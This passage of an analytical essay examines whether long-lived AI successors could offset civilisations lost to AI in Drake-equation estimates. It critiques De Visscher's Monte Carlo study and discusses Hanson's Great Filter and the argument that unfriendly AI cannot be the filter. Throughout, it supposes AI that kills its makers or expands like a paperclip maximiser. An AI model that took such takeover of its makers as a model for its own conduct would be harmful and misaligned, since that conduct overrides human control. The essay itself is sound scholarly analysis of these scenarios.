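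Rees applies this to the Drake equation in a later article for The Conversation. He writes that an organic civilisation may last for "millennia at most", while its electronic descendants could continue for billions of years. If the equation included them, there might be more civilisations than people had thought, most of them artificial. This argument doesn't require AI to kill its makers. In the Nautilus essay, Rees allows that the makers might still be living on their home planet. In that case $k$, the share of civilisations that AI ends, could be zero, and successors would add to the count.

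Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019), in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, separate the search for life from the search for intelligence. They expect the search for biological life to carry on much as before, since microbes and plants do not build computers. But SETI may need to change, because older civilisations may long ago have passed the Singularity, their term for the point at which computers overtake the brain. Computers like ours work best in cold, dry, non-corrosive surroundings, so Gale and colleagues suggest that advanced machines would be better suited to space than to a habitable planet. The machines might stay at Lagrangian points, where the gravity of two larger bodies lets a small object keep its position. A photographic search of such points near Earth and the Moon, published in 1980, found nothing. Around another star, the distinction makes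 little practical difference, because a radio telescope could not tell whether a signal came from a planet or from a Lagrangian point near it.

Gale and colleagues call the Singularity inevitable, but their evidence is mostly about computing power and game-playing programs. They also point out that elephants have more than twice as many neurons as humans, and that bees navigate, forage and communicate with only about a million, so raw capacity is a poor guide to intelligence. Even if we knew when machines would overtake brains, we couldn't infer from that how long the machines would last.

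### Possible, likely and long-lasting successors

The claims that machines could succeed their makers, that they usually do, and that they last far longer each need their own evidence, because the first does not imply the other two.

**Machine successors are possible.** A successor would have to be an AI that can at least match its makers and keep itself running without them. Dick assumed that such AI could exist, which was contentious in 2003 but is much less so now that serious forecasts put it a few years away. A successor also doesn't need a living planet. Wright and colleagues note that Earth probably has less than a billion years of habitability left but could still host technology after that, as Mars does today.

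The claim that machine successors are likely generalises from Earth to societies about which nobody knows anything. Shostak states this assumption openly, writing "Assuming that something similar happens to other technological societies". His one example, humanity, has not yet produced a successor.

The count depends heavily on the claim that machine successors last much longer than their makers, but this has the weakest evidence of the claims behind the view. Dick argues that machines could have "effective immortality" because they could repair and update themselves, pass on everything they know to the next generation, and tolerate vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures. These are good reasons to think machines could escape ageing and many natural disasters, but the machines might still destroy one another or stop maintaining themselves.

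Technology could also outlast its makers without any intelligent successor. Wright and colleagues suggest that solar collectors on an airless moon might remain detectable for hundreds of millions of years after their builders had gone. Such a relic would extend the time a civilisation counts as observable even though no intelligence survived, so discovering a very old technosignature would not by itself prove Dick right.

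### The offset in numbers

Suppose that one civilisation arises per century, so that the birth rate $B$ is 0.01 a year, and that each would last 10,000 years without AI. The Galaxy would then contain 100 at a time. Now let AI end 99 per cent of them at the age of 200. If no machines survive, the count becomes

$$N = 0.01 \times (0.01 \times 10{,}000 + 0.99 \times 200) = 0.01 \times 298 \approx 3.$$

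AI has cost each civilisation an average of $0.99 \times 9{,}800 = 9{,}702$ detectable years. To restore the count to 100, successors must add that many back:

$$s\,d\,L_m \ge 9{,}702,$$

where $d$ is the fraction of a successor's life during which it is detectable. The table shows what this requires for different machine lifetimes. The last column assumes that successors are always detectable.

| Successor's lifetime | Required $s \times d$ | Average time between new successors |
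|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 97% | 100 years |
| 100,000 years | 9.7% | 1,000 years |
| 1 million years | 0.97% | 10,000 years |
| 100 million years | 0.0097% | 1 million years |
| 1 billion years | 0.00097% | 10 million years |

If mach successors last no longer than their makers would have, nearly every civilisation has to leave one to restore the count. If they last a million years, about one civilisation in a hundred has to leave one, and if they last a hundred million years, about one in ten thousand. In the last case, 10,000 civilisations arise in a typical million years, AI kills 9,900 of them, and one leaves a machine that survives. The Galaxy still contains about 97 machine successors and three biological civilisations at any given time.

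More civilisations must leave successors if those successors are hard to detect. If a million-year successor is detectable for only 1 per cent of its life, 97 per cent of civilisations must leave one to restore the count. On Dick's dates, no machine in the Galaxy can be more than about five billion years old, so raising $L_m$ beyond that would not increase the number present today. With these losses, restoring the count therefore requires the product of $s$ and $d$ to be at least about two in a million.

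If machine successors restore the number of observable civilisations, they return it only to what it would have been without AI, which is 0.001 if one civilisation arises every ten million years.

### Why a rare class can dominate, and when it doesn't

A short formula gives the advantage that long-lived civilisations have in a count at one moment. If a fraction $p$ of civilisations last $L_{\text{long}}$ and the rest last $L_{\text{short}}$, the long-lived share of those present is

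$$\frac{p\,L_{\text{long}}}{p\,L_{\text{long}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{short}}}.$$

Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, compare this to an old-growth forest. Trees that live for more than a thousand years might be 1 per cent of all the trees that ever grow there, but 10 per cent of those standing when someone visits. For both figures to hold, the formula implies that these trees would have to live about eleven times as long as the others.

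The effect can also be much smaller. Kipping and colleagues model the lifetimes of all intelligences with a single constant hazard rate, and find that those we would detect last, on average, only twice as long as intelligences overall. A Galaxy full of machines would require some civilisations to face a much lower hazard rate than others, or one that falls as they get older.

*Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* includes a model of this kind. A civilisation's chance of ending rises during its first thousand years, stays constant until ten thousand, and then falls with age, as it might once machines had taken over. Half of the ten million simulated lifetimes are shorter than about 800 years, but more than 1 per cent exceed a million years. If those long-lived civilisations were always detectable, they would be just about enough to offset the losses in the example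 above. But the falling risk is an input to the model, so the result only illustrates what would follow if the danger declined. According to the paper, there may be no technosignatures that last more than a million years.

Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, show how much depends on that assumption. They argue that when technology needs energy and maintenance to keep emitting, long-lived examples should be rarer than short-lived ones. In their model, the probability of a lifetime $L$ is proportional to $L^{-\alpha}$, for lifetimes from one year to a billion years. The larger the exponent $\alpha$, the rarer long lives are. Longer-lived technologies are more likely to be present at any given time, so the distribution of lifetimes among those present is proportional to $L^{1-\alpha}$. The next table shows some consequences for a constant birth rate.

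| Exponent $\alpha$ | Average lifetime | Share that last over a million years | Their share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 million years | 1 in 3 | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 32,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 2 | 21 years | 1 in a million | 33% |
| 3 | 2 years | 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% |

The very short averages in the lower rows come partly from the one-year minimum. With a minimum of a century, the last average would be 200 years instead of two, but the long-lived class would still stop dominating at an exponent of around two.

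Balbi and Grimaldi show that Lindy's law, the observation that technologies which have already lasted a long time tend to go on lasting, may not be good news for machine successors. If a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its current age, the exponent $\alpha$ must be greater than two. If it can expect to last as long again as it already has, $\alpha$ is exactly three, the value in the bottom row. If the law is about the median, so that a technology has an even chance of lasting as long again, $\alpha$ is two. Using the median rather than the mean raises million-year technology's share of the count from practically none to a third.

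Dick and Rees could fairly reply that machine successors are a new kind of thing, and that a curve for ordinary technology doesn't apply to them. Unlike a radio transmitter, a successor would gather its own energy and repair itself. If successors do form a separate class with a very low hazard rate, they can dominate the count however quickly everything else fails. But then $L_m$ is an assumption about that class, and the number of successors in the Galaxy is proportional to it. Assuming a hundred million years instead of a million gives a hundred times as many successors, and no observation yet favours either figure.

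### Societies that never build independent AI

Dick's argument that successors are likely depends on his Intelligence Principle, which holds that societies increase their intelligence whenever they can. He acknowledges that people who predict a machine takeover may underestimate "moral and ethical brakes", since replacing a whole species would be far more controversial than abortion is in the United States. He answers that such objections ignore cultural evolution and will lose their force over time, but this comes close to assuming the principle in order to defend it.

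Competition is the better argument for Dick's principle, but it applies only where there are competitors. A planet with one government could ban independent AI without losing to a neighbour that allowed it. Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, adopts the principle but concedes that we can't predict whether an alien culture would reject a postbiological future for religious or philosophical reasons. He still expects civilisations to build thinking machines, because they must leave their planets to survive and space is lethal to biological creatures. That gives them a reason to build capable probes, but not to hand over control or to die out.

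Some societies might build AI and deliberately keep it weak. Dick quotes a 1966 proposal by MacGowan and Ordway, who thought that a society could avoid domination by its automata only if it kept them well below its own intelligence and regularly destroyed them or cleared their memories. Such machines would make poor successors. Other societies might never want independent AI, perhaps because they place little value on knowledge or are content with simpler tools.

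Over long periods a ban is likely to fail, which supports Dick's hypothesis. If a ban had one chance in a thousand of collapsing each year, half of all such bans would fail within about 700 years, and only one in 22,000 would last 10,000 years. A delay of several centuries matters a great deal to Garrett's hypothesis, in which AI has to destroy a civilisation before it settles other worlds, but it hardly affects Dick's, because a successor that starts a thousand years late can still last for a million.

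Civilisations that never build AI are also a bigger problem for the claim that AI explains the empty sky than for the view that machine successors restore the count. A handful of them that later spread would be enough to refute the first view. The second needs only a small minority of civilisations to leave successors, so it could hold even if a great many never built AI.

In fact, refusals don't change the offset condition at all, provided that the societies that refuse would otherwise have lasted as long as the rest. Let $q$ be the share of civilisations that build independent AI, $k'$ the share of those builders that it kills, and $s'$ the share of builders that leave a successor. Then $k = qk'$ and $s = qs'$, and the condition becomes

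$$q\,s'\,d\,L_m \ge q\,k'(L_b - T).$$

The $q$ cancels. A society without independent AI leaves no successor, but it doesn't lose any biological years to AI either.

Dick's stronger claim, that most civilisations are machines, is much more vulnerable. It fails if we change the earlier example so that 90 per cent of societies refuse to build independent AI. Among the remaining tenth, AI still kills 99 per cent, and one in a hundred leaves a successor that is detectable for a million years. The average across all civilisations is then about 9,030 biological years and 1,000 machine years. The machine years slightly exceed the biological years lost to AI, but nine out of ten civilisations in the Galaxy are still biological.

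## A simulation that sets the extra step against the longer life

Machine civilisations may arise less often than the biological ones that build them and still be more numerous, if they last long enough. Dick's ratio of a million machine civilisations to one biological one depends on a single lifetime for each kind, and other lifetimes give very different ratios. In 2020 De Visscher, who works in chemical engineering at Concordia University in Montreal, instead gave every factor in the Drake equation a wide range of values. He ran the equation once for biological civilisations and once for machine civilisations, then compared the results. In every case he tried, machine civilisations were more likely to be found than biological ones.

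He considers this conclusion very robust, even though his estimates of $N$ span nearly 20 orders of magnitude. Some of that robustness is real, but much of it comes from how he scored the results.

### Drawing the numbers at random

De Visscher uses a Monte Carlo simulation. In each trial, a computer picks a random value for every factor and multiplies the values to get one possible value of $N$. He ran at least 500,000 trials for each figure he reports. The result is a distribution instead of a single estimate, so he can calculate, for example, how often $N$ exceeds one.

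The results depend heavily on how the simulation picks lifetimes. If every lifetime from 100 years to 10 billion were equally likely, 90 per cent of the picks would be over a billion years and only one in 10,000 would be under a million. That would be a strong assumption in favour of long lifetimes, even though giving every lifetime the same chance looks neutral.

A log-uniform distribution avoids this by making every factor of ten equally likely. There are eight factors of ten between 100 and 10 billion, so a lifetime has one chance in eight of lying between 100 and 1,000 years, one in eight of lying between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on. To draw a value $x$ between $a$ and $b$, the computer picks a number $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and sets

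$$x = a\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^u.$$

The median and the mean are

$$\text{median} = \sqrt{ab}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{b-a}{\ln(b/a)}.$$

For lifetimes from 100 to 10 billion years, the median is a million years and the mean is about 540 million. The mean is so much higher because nine-tenths of it comes from the one draw in eight that exceeds a billion years.

Researchers often use this distribution when they don't know even the rough size of a quantity. *Bayesian approach to SETI* (2018) uses it for the average number of signals crossing Earth's orbit, to "give equal weight to all orders of magnitude". Researchers still have to choose the two ends of the range, and the mean depends heavily on the upper one. If lifetimes stopped at one billion years instead of ten, the median would fall only to about 320,000 years, but the mean would drop to 62 million.

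### The ranges

Most of De Visscher's ranges come from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which used them to estimate how likely it is that humanity is alone.

| Factor | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year, $R_*$ | 1 to 100 | 10 |
| Fraction of stars with planets, $f_p$ | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 |
| Habitable planets per system, $n_e$ | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 |
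| Fraction of those with life, $f_l$ | 0 to 1, not log-uniform | 0.13 |
| Fraction of those with intelligence, $f_i$ | 0.001 to 1 | 0.03 |
| Chance that an intelligent species can communicate between stars, $f_{c,b}$ | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that it builds an AI that can do so, $f_{c,\mathrm{AI}}$ | 0.0001 to 1 | 0.01 |

The factor for life has a different form, $f_l = 1 - e^{-k}$, where $k$ is the average number of times life would start on a habitable planet. The logarithm of $k$ follows a bell curve. Sandberg and colleagues gave this curve a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because estimates of how easily life begins differ by about 200 orders of magnitude. De Visscher thought this far too wide, because at the curve's low end life would need a universe vastly larger than the observable one to start even once, and nobody can test that. For reasons he admits were pragmatic,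 he chose a much narrower curve, tuned so that $N$ would roughly match the values obtained by mixing published estimates at random.

The extra step for machines is his own addition:

$$f_{c,\mathrm{AI}} = f_{c,b}^2.$$

This makes the second step as hard as the first. If a tenth of intelligent species learn to communicate between the stars, then a tenth of those, or a hundredth of all intelligent species, go on to build an AI that can. Squaring a number between 0.01 and 1 gives a number between 0.0001 and 1, which is the range in the table.

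The rule also means that the share of communicating species that go on to build such an AI is $f_{c,b}$ itself, so it lies between 1 and 100 per cent, with a median of 10 per cent. There is no evidence for this figure. It isn't obvious why the two steps should be equally difficult, or why a species that finds one hard should find the other hard too. A species that lived under permanent cloud, for example, might develop radio astronomy very late and still build excellent computers.

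### The lifetimes

Every lifetime lies between 100 years and 10 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues chose that upper limit because the Galaxy is too young for longer lifetimes to have added to the present count.

In the base case, machine lifetimes are log-uniform, with a median of a million years. De Visscher thought this optimistic for biological civilisations, given how many ways they have to destroy themselves, so he skewed their distribution until the median was 1,000 years but kept the same ends. If $u$ and $v$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, his description amounts to

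$$L_b = 10^{\,2+8u^3}, \qquad L_m = 10^{\,2+8v}.$$

Cubing $u$ pushes most biological lifetimes towards the short end, and half of them fall between 100 and 1,000 years. About one in eleven still exceeds 100 million years.

He then varied the lifetimes in two ways. In an equal-lifetimes case, biological civilisations get the same distribution as machines, which tests whether machines can prevail despite the extra step when they don't live longer. In a long-lived-machines case, biological lifetimes return to the base distribution, and machine lifetimes have a median of 100 million years and a mean of a billion.

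### What came out

De Visscher counts a kind of civilisation as present in the Milky Way if its $N$ is above one, and as present in the observable universe if its $N$ is above $10^{-10}$, because the universe has roughly ten billion times as many chances to produce one. These thresholds are approximate, since an expected number of exactly one still leaves a 37 per cent chance that the Galaxy is empty. But Sandberg and colleagues found that using the threshold instead of the exact probability hardly changed their result.

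He calls a trial "artificial" if machines pass the threshold, "biological" if only biological civilisations do, and "neither" if both fall short.

| | Base case | Equal lifetimes | Long-lived machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median machine lifetime (years) | 1 million | 1 million | 100 million |
| Median biological lifetime (years) | 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Median $N$, machines | 0.679 | 0.679 | 103 |
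| Median $N$, biological | 0.460 | 68.3 | 0.460 |
| Milky Way: artificial | 48.2% | 48.0% | 75.0% |
| Milky Way: biological | 15.7% | 29.1% | 3.4% |
| Milky Way: neither | 36.1% | 22.9% | 21.6% |
| Universe: artificial | 99.52% | 99.52% | 99.97% |
| Universe: biological | 0.35% | 0.43% | 0.008% |
| Universe: neither | 0.13% | 0.05% | 0.022% |

The estimates vary enormously around the medians. In the base case, the 1st percentile for biological civilisations is about three per billion galaxies, and the 99th is 37 million in the Milky Way. An earlier simulation by the astrophysicist Duncan Forgan estimated between 360 and 38,000 advanced civilisations in the Galaxy, a range that falls between the 81st and 91st percentiles here.

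De Visscher also changed the other factors. With newer estimates of how many stars have an Earth-like planet in the right orbit, $N$ roughly doubled and the artificial share rose by about four points. He then assumed that stellar winds strip the air from most such planets, so he cut the number of habitable planets. That made $N$ about a hundred times smaller, and the Milky Way was artificial in about 25 per cent of trials, biological in 13 per cent and empty in 62 per cent.

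The most severe test makes life very rare, with a median $f_l$ of about four in a billion billion. The Milky Way is then empty in about 95 per cent of trials and the observable universe in about 70 per cent. Machine civilisations still outnumber biological ones more often than the reverse, in 3.5 per cent of trials against 1.5 per cent for the Galaxy and 25 per cent against 5 per cent for the universe.

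His repeated simulations agreed to within a few tenths of a percentage point. That shows he ran enough trials, but not whether the ranges are right.

### Who gets the shared galaxies

In the base case the two medians are 0.460 and 0.679, so each kind of civilisation is present in somewhat under half the trials. Yet the artificial share is three times the biological share, because De Visscher counts a trial as artificial whenever machines are present, however many biological civilisations exist alongside them.

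It is possible to take the shared trials out again. Drawing biological $N$ from his stated distributions puts it above one in about 45 per cent of base-case trials. Machines are present in 48 per cent, and at least one kind is present in 64 per cent, so both must be present in about $45 + 48 - 64 = 29$ per cent. The same sum for the other cases gives this:

| Milky Way | Machines only | Biological only | Both | Neither |
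|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 19% | 16% | 29% | 36% |
| Equal lifetimes | 7% | 29% | 41% | 23% |
| Long-lived machines | 33% | 3% | 42% | 22% |

Leaving out the trials that contain both kinds of civilisation reduces the machines' lead in the base case from 48 per cent against 16 to 19 against 16. The equal-lifetimes case changes much more. Biological civilisations are present in about 70 per cent of its trials and machines in 48 per cent, and a galaxy with only biological civilisations is about four times as likely as one with only machines. The scoring still puts machines ahead, by 48.0 per cent to 29.1, because it credits the shared trials to them.

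The rule also explains why the artificial share hardly changes between the first two columns of results. The median number of biological civilisations rises about 150-fold, but adding more of them cannot remove any trial from the artificial share.

At the scale of the universe, the result depends almost entirely on the rule for trials that contain both kinds. In the base case, the 1st percentile of $N$ is above $10^{-10}$ for both kinds, so both are present in at least 98 per cent of trials. If De Visscher had counted these shared trials as biological, the universe would have come out more than 99 per cent biological on the same numbers. The 99.52 per cent figure is therefore no evidence about which kind is more common.

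He defends the rule by arguing that machines would spread more widely than their makers. He expects an AI to make fast jumps over thousands of light-years, partly to protect itself against local disasters, and then to fill in the space around each new base. Its makers would spread much more slowly, if at all, so machines would be everywhere and biological civilisations comparatively sparse. This is a reasonable hypothesis about what machines might do, but it isn't a result of the simulation. The Drake equation has no factor for spreading, and under the rule a machine civilisation counts as dominant whether it fills the Galaxy or never leaves its home system. He acknowledges that a better estimate would need a simulation of the spread.

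### A missing factor of ten

Machine lifetimes in the base case follow the same distribution as biological lifetimes in the equal-lifetimes case. Those two sets of results should therefore differ only because the machines face an extra hurdle, and comparing them shows how large a penalty it imposed.

| | Biological, equal lifetimes | Machines, base case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | $1.10\times10^{-7}$ | $1.04\times10^{-9}$ | 106 |
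| Median | 68.3 | 0.679 | 101 |
| 99th percentile | $2.51\times10^{8}$ | $2.52\times10^{6}$ | 100 |

The penalty is a factor of 100 throughout. But if $f_{c,\mathrm{AI}}$ ranged from 0.0001 to 1, as De Visscher writes, its median would be 0.01, compared with 0.1 for $f_{c,b}$, and the medians of $N$ would differ by a factor of about ten. The gap would also shrink towards the top of the distribution, where both probabilities are near one. A range of 0.0001 to 0.01 would produce the published figures. Recalculating the equal-lifetimes case with a fixed penalty of 100 also gives 23 per cent of trials with neither kind of civilisation in the Milky Way, which matches his 22.9 per cent.

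If that is what happened, the published results understate how common machine civilisations are. With the stated range, their median number in the base case would be about seven instead of 0.679, and they would be present in close to 60 per cent of trials instead of 48. The mistake in the penalty and the rule for shared trials bias the results in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

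### Which kind is more numerous

*SETI in 2020* (Wright, 2021), a review of the year's research, summarises the paper as arguing that artificial intelligences "should outnumber" biological ones in the Galaxy. De Visscher's scoring measures presence, not numbers, although most people would read "dominant" as Wright did. In the equal-lifetimes case, the median number of biological civilisations is a hundred times the median number of machine ones.

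The question of numbers has a fairly neat answer. Dividing one Drake equation by the other removes every factor that they share:

$$\frac{N_{\mathrm{AI}}}{N_b} = \frac{f_{c,\mathrm{AI}}}{f_{c,b}}\cdot\frac{L_m}{L_b} = f_{c,b}\,\frac{L_m}{L_b}.$$

Wright and colleagues use the same method to compare planets with detectable technology to planets with detectable life. Star formation, habitable planets, and the origins of life and intelligence all cancel out, and De Visscher's result is robust only in this respect. Making life rarer leaves more galaxies empty but can't change which kind of civilisation is more common, so the rare-life run could not test that question.

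With $f_{c,b} = 10^{-2w}$, where $w$ is another random number between 0 and 1, machines are more numerous in the base case whenever $v > u^3 + w/4$. Averaging over all three random numbers gives the share of trials in which that happens:

$$\int_0^1 \tfrac34\left(1-\tfrac{w}{4}\right)^{4/3}dw \approx 0.63.$$

The next table has the corresponding shares for all three cases, first with the rule as De Visscher states it and then with the fixed penalty of 100 that his figures imply.

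| Share of trials in which machines outnumber biological civilisations | Stated rule | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 63% | 51% |
| Equal lifetimes | 39% | 28% |
| Long-lived machines | 85% | 78% |

So machines are usually more numerous than biological intelligences if they last much longer, and usually less numerous if they last no longer. This is much weaker than the conclusion in the paper's abstract that the likelihood of artificial intelligence "far exceeds" that of biological intelligence in all cases.

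The same percentages can also be used to answer a question that De Visscher did not ask. In his model, AI never harms its makers, so adding machines can only raise the total. When he writes that longer life may offset the filter, he therefore means that machines may become as numerous as their makers despite the filter.

Suppose instead that AI ended every civilisation almost as soon as it became detectable. In the offset condition, $s\,d\,L_m \ge k(L_b - T)$, $k$ is then 1 and $T$ is close to zero. If successors are always detectable, the condition becomes $s L_m \ge L_b$. Since $s$ is the share of communicating species that leave machines, this is the same as the condition for $N_{\mathrm{AI}}$ to be at least $N_b$. On his stated ranges, machines would therefore make up for the loss of practically every biological civilisation in 63 per cent of base-case trials, or in 39 per cent with equal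 lifetimes.

### Medians, means and the chance of at least one

Whether long life compensates for the extra step also depends on which statistic one compares. De Visscher writes that the two effects roughly cancel in the base case. He is comparing medians, which are close at 0.679 and 0.460. The chances of at least one civilisation of each kind are also close, at 48 and 45 per cent.

The median machine lifetime is a thousand times the median biological one, but the mean machine lifetime, about 540 million years, is only 2.9 times the biological mean of about 190 million. The ratio of the means is smaller because the roughly 4 per cent of biological lifetimes that exceed a billion years account for almost nine-tenths of the biological mean. Machine lifetimes exceed a billion years in 12.5 per cent of draws, about 2.9 times as often, so their mean is larger by about the same factor.

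Averaging $N$ over all trials gives about eight million biological civilisations in the Galaxy and, on the stated range for $f_{c,\mathrm{AI}}$, about 12 million machine civilisations. With the penalty of 100 that the published figures imply, the machine average falls to about 240,000. Biological civilisations then outnumber machine civilisations by 35 to 1 on the mean, although machine civilisations are slightly more numerous on the median. De Visscher's own percentiles also show this reversal, with a 99th percentile of 37 million for biological civilisations and 2.5 million for machines.

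Averages like these can be nearly useless as a guide to any one galaxy. Using most of the same ranges, Sandberg and colleagues found a mean of 27 million civilisations and a median of 0.32. A few trials with extremely large numbers of civilisations raise the mean, while more than half the trials have fewer than one.

The right statistic depends on what the spread in lifetimes represents. If it represents real variety, with some civilisations in the Galaxy dying after a century and others lasting a billion years, the number present is the birth rate times the mean lifetime. The median is then irrelevant, and machines have an advantage of 2.9 in the base case instead of 1,000. If the spread instead represents our ignorance of the average lifetime in our Galaxy, each trial is a different guess at that average, and the share of trials in which machines come out ahead is a meaningful statistic.

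De Visscher defines $L$ as the mean duration of civilisations, so he presumably intends the spread to represent ignorance. Yet in one base-case trial in eleven, biological civilisations last more than 100 million years on average, which is odd given that he lowered their median because he expects them to destroy themselves. That reason concerns individual civilisations, and a few rare survivors can still keep the average high, as Wright and colleagues note for technology in general. Balbi and Grimaldi doubt that a "typical" lifetime exists, since the possible values may be so widely spread that the average is uninformative.

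The base case also assumes much longer biological lifetimes than the writers who expect machines to dominate do. Its mean is 190 million years, while Rees expects "millennia at most". If biological civilisations averaged 1,000 years and machines kept their mean of 540 million, the ratio of means would be 540,000, and a hundredfold penalty would barely matter. The comparison of means therefore depends on the very long lifetimes at the end of each distribution, which astronomers know least about. This isn't a reason to prefer the 1,000-year mean.

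### Where the machine lifetimes come from

The simulation includes no reason why machines should last a million years, or a hundred million. De Visscher took the first figure from a range meant to reflect how little we know about the lifetime of any civilisation, and chose the second to test the effect of especially durable machines. He gives a reason for shortening biological lives, but doesn't discuss whether machines might also destroy themselves. In all three cases, he gives machines lifetimes at least as long as those of their makers.

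Swapping the two base-case lifetime distributions gives machines a median of 1,000 years and biological civilisations a median of a million. Machines are then more numerous in only 18 per cent of trials under the stated rule, compared with 63 per cent in the base case. The whole difference is due to the assumption about lifetimes, since everything else is unchanged.

A log-uniform distribution can also overstate lifetimes if long lives are harder to achieve than short ones, as Balbi and Grimaldi argue. In their family of curves, De Visscher's distribution of machine lifetimes has the exponent $\alpha = 1$. Raising $\alpha$ to 1.5, with the same ends of 100 years and 10 billion, lowers the median from a million years to 400 and the mean from 540 million to a million. The typical machine would then have a shorter life than the typical biological civilisation in his base case. Intelligent machines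 that repair themselves may well last longer, but this needs an argument about machines, because the distribution was chosen to express ignorance.

### "Detectable" and "technological"

De Visscher calls the civilisations he counts "detectable", and gives the probability of a space dominated by "detectable artificial intelligence". But he defines $L$ as the mean duration of "technological civilizations", which could include years when they were undetectable. His results could therefore describe either detectable civilisations or all technological ones, depending on which word one takes literally.

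If every machine in the simulation is detectable, $L_m$ covers only the years in which it could be seen, and the results apply directly to the number of observable civilisations. If the machines are only assumed to be technological, $L_m$ is how long they exist, and it must be multiplied by $d$, the fraction of that time during which they are detectable. Machines that were detectable for 1 per cent of their lives would outnumber fully detectable biological civilisations in 40 per cent of base-case trials under the stated rule, rather than 63 per cent. With the penalty of 100, the share would fall from 51 to 30 per cent.

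The makers could also be more visible than their longer-lived successors, because a technosignature can long outlast the society that built it.

In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) consider the total number of civilisations in the Galaxy probably irrelevant to the absence of signals, because it leaves out their distance from Earth. In their Monte Carlo simulation, habitable planets move at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which a civilisation can send and receive interstellar signals. They then calculate the chance that a signal from within a limited distance has reached Earth during the roughly 65 years in which humanity could have received one. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance is below 42 per cent even if habitable planets are common, and below 6 per cent if planets usually take as long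 as Earth did to reach the Space Age.

Spahn and Teufl give machines no lifetime of their own, so their model can't be used to decide between De Visscher's cases. But they consider a detection distance of hundreds of light-years reasonably generous. A circle with a radius of 300 light-years covers about one part in 28,000 of a disc 100,000 light-years across. Even in a galaxy with 68 civilisations, the median for biological ones in De Visscher's equal-lifetimes case, the chance that any of them lies within that circle is about one in 400. Machines could improve the odds of detection by spreading, which his equation leaves out, or by building things that can be detected from much further away.

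De Visscher, by contrast, suggests that efficient machines would leave no visible trace, because they would regard detectable emissions as wasted resources. That is hard to reconcile with counting them as "detectable". It would also make $d$ close to zero, so a Galaxy full of such machines would add almost nothing to the number of observable civilisations.

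## The objection that lasting machines would be visible

If machine successors outlast their makers and spread between the stars, they are the lasting, expanding life that Hanson's Great Filter is supposed to prevent. An AI that killed its makers and then settled the Galaxy would replace one civilisation with a much more visible one. Nobody has seen such a civilisation, so AI of this kind is a poor explanation for why we see no others.

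### How the argument developed

The argument follows almost directly from Hanson's definition of the filter. In *Beware Future Filters* (2010), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he credits it to Katja Grace, who had just finished an undergraduate thesis arguing that the filters still ahead of us are bigger than we would otherwise think. A powerful unfriendly AI, meaning one whose goals are bad for its makers, can't be one of those filters if it would leave visible traces in the universe. Hanson writes that "we'd see the paperclips out there", a reference to the stock example of an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

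For the same reason, he rules out descendants whose values drift away from ours and fast-spreading "grey goo" (swarms of tiny self-copying machines) as candidates for the filter. That leaves slow grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian government that stops growth, and hostile aliens. He thinks none of these is likely to destroy nearly every civilisation, and he suspects that almost all of the filter is in our past, perhaps at the origin of life.

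Gregory Lewis's *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* starts from a remark by Hanson in another post: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". People often believe both that the filter lies ahead of us and that hostile AI is the main danger, but Lewis argues that the more confident someone is in one belief, the less confident they should be in the other. If the filter lies ahead of us, many civilisations have reached our stage and then failed without producing expanding machines, so hostile AI can't be what usually stops them. If hostile AI is the main danger, there can't have been many civilisations like ours, or we would see their machines.

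Lewis also posted the piece on the forum LessWrong, as *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI, replied that his colleagues had always thought so. In his view, hostile AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle. If biological creatures had to travel themselves, the difficulty of keeping them alive might be part of the filter. AI removes that difficulty, so something else has to be stopping more civilisations than we thought.

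Another reader asked whether anyone had ever seriously argued that the lack of visible alien civilisations makes hostile AI more likely. The person who had mentioned the idea searched and found only refutations. Bailey and Garrett have since published versions of the argument.

*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014), also on LessWrong, argues briefly that AI could "easily" colonise the universe, so the filter must come before a civilisation can build it. If AI is easy to build, humanity could already have built it or be about to. Humanity has therefore already passed the filter, unless AI is hard to build.

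The second option is harder to defend now than it was in 2014, because serious forecasts now predict that AI will replace the best human researchers within a year or two. One reader suggested a third option, that some other cause might reliably kill species just before they build AI. The century before AI would have to be very dangerous, since cutting Garrett's 100 million civilisations to one in that time would mean destroying about 17 per cent of the survivors every year. Another reader doubted that this could happen everywhere, since different civilisations would invent things in different orders.

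### Dangerous to its makers, but not a filter

The argument concerns what AI leaves behind, and provides very little evidence about whether its makers survive. Suppose that AI kills its makers in 99 per cent of the civilisations that build it, that nine in ten of those AIs go on to expand, and that every civilisation that survives AI expands too. About 90 per cent of civilisations that build AI would then produce something that expands, only a tenth fewer than if all the makers had survived.

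Hanson measures the filter in powers of ten. More than $10^{20}$ stars are in view and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the filter must cut the odds by at least 20 powers of ten. In the example, AI contributes $-\log_{10}(0.901)$, or about 0.045 of a power of ten, which is roughly 0.2 per cent of that total. To account for even a tenth of the filter, AI would have to stop 99 per cent of civilisations from leaving anything that expands. If every AI that killed its makers went on to expand, AI would contribute nothing to the filter, however dangerous it was to its makers.

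Lewis goes a step further and takes the silence as substantial evidence that AI makes up a smaller share of the threats to humanity's survival. He has the direction right, but "substantial" depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose that civilisations are equally likely to be common or so rare that we could never see another, and that one of three fates awaits nearly all of them. An empty sky rules out the cases in which civilisations are common and something spreads. With invented starting odds, the result is:

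| Usual fate of a civilisation like ours | Before looking | After finding an empty sky |
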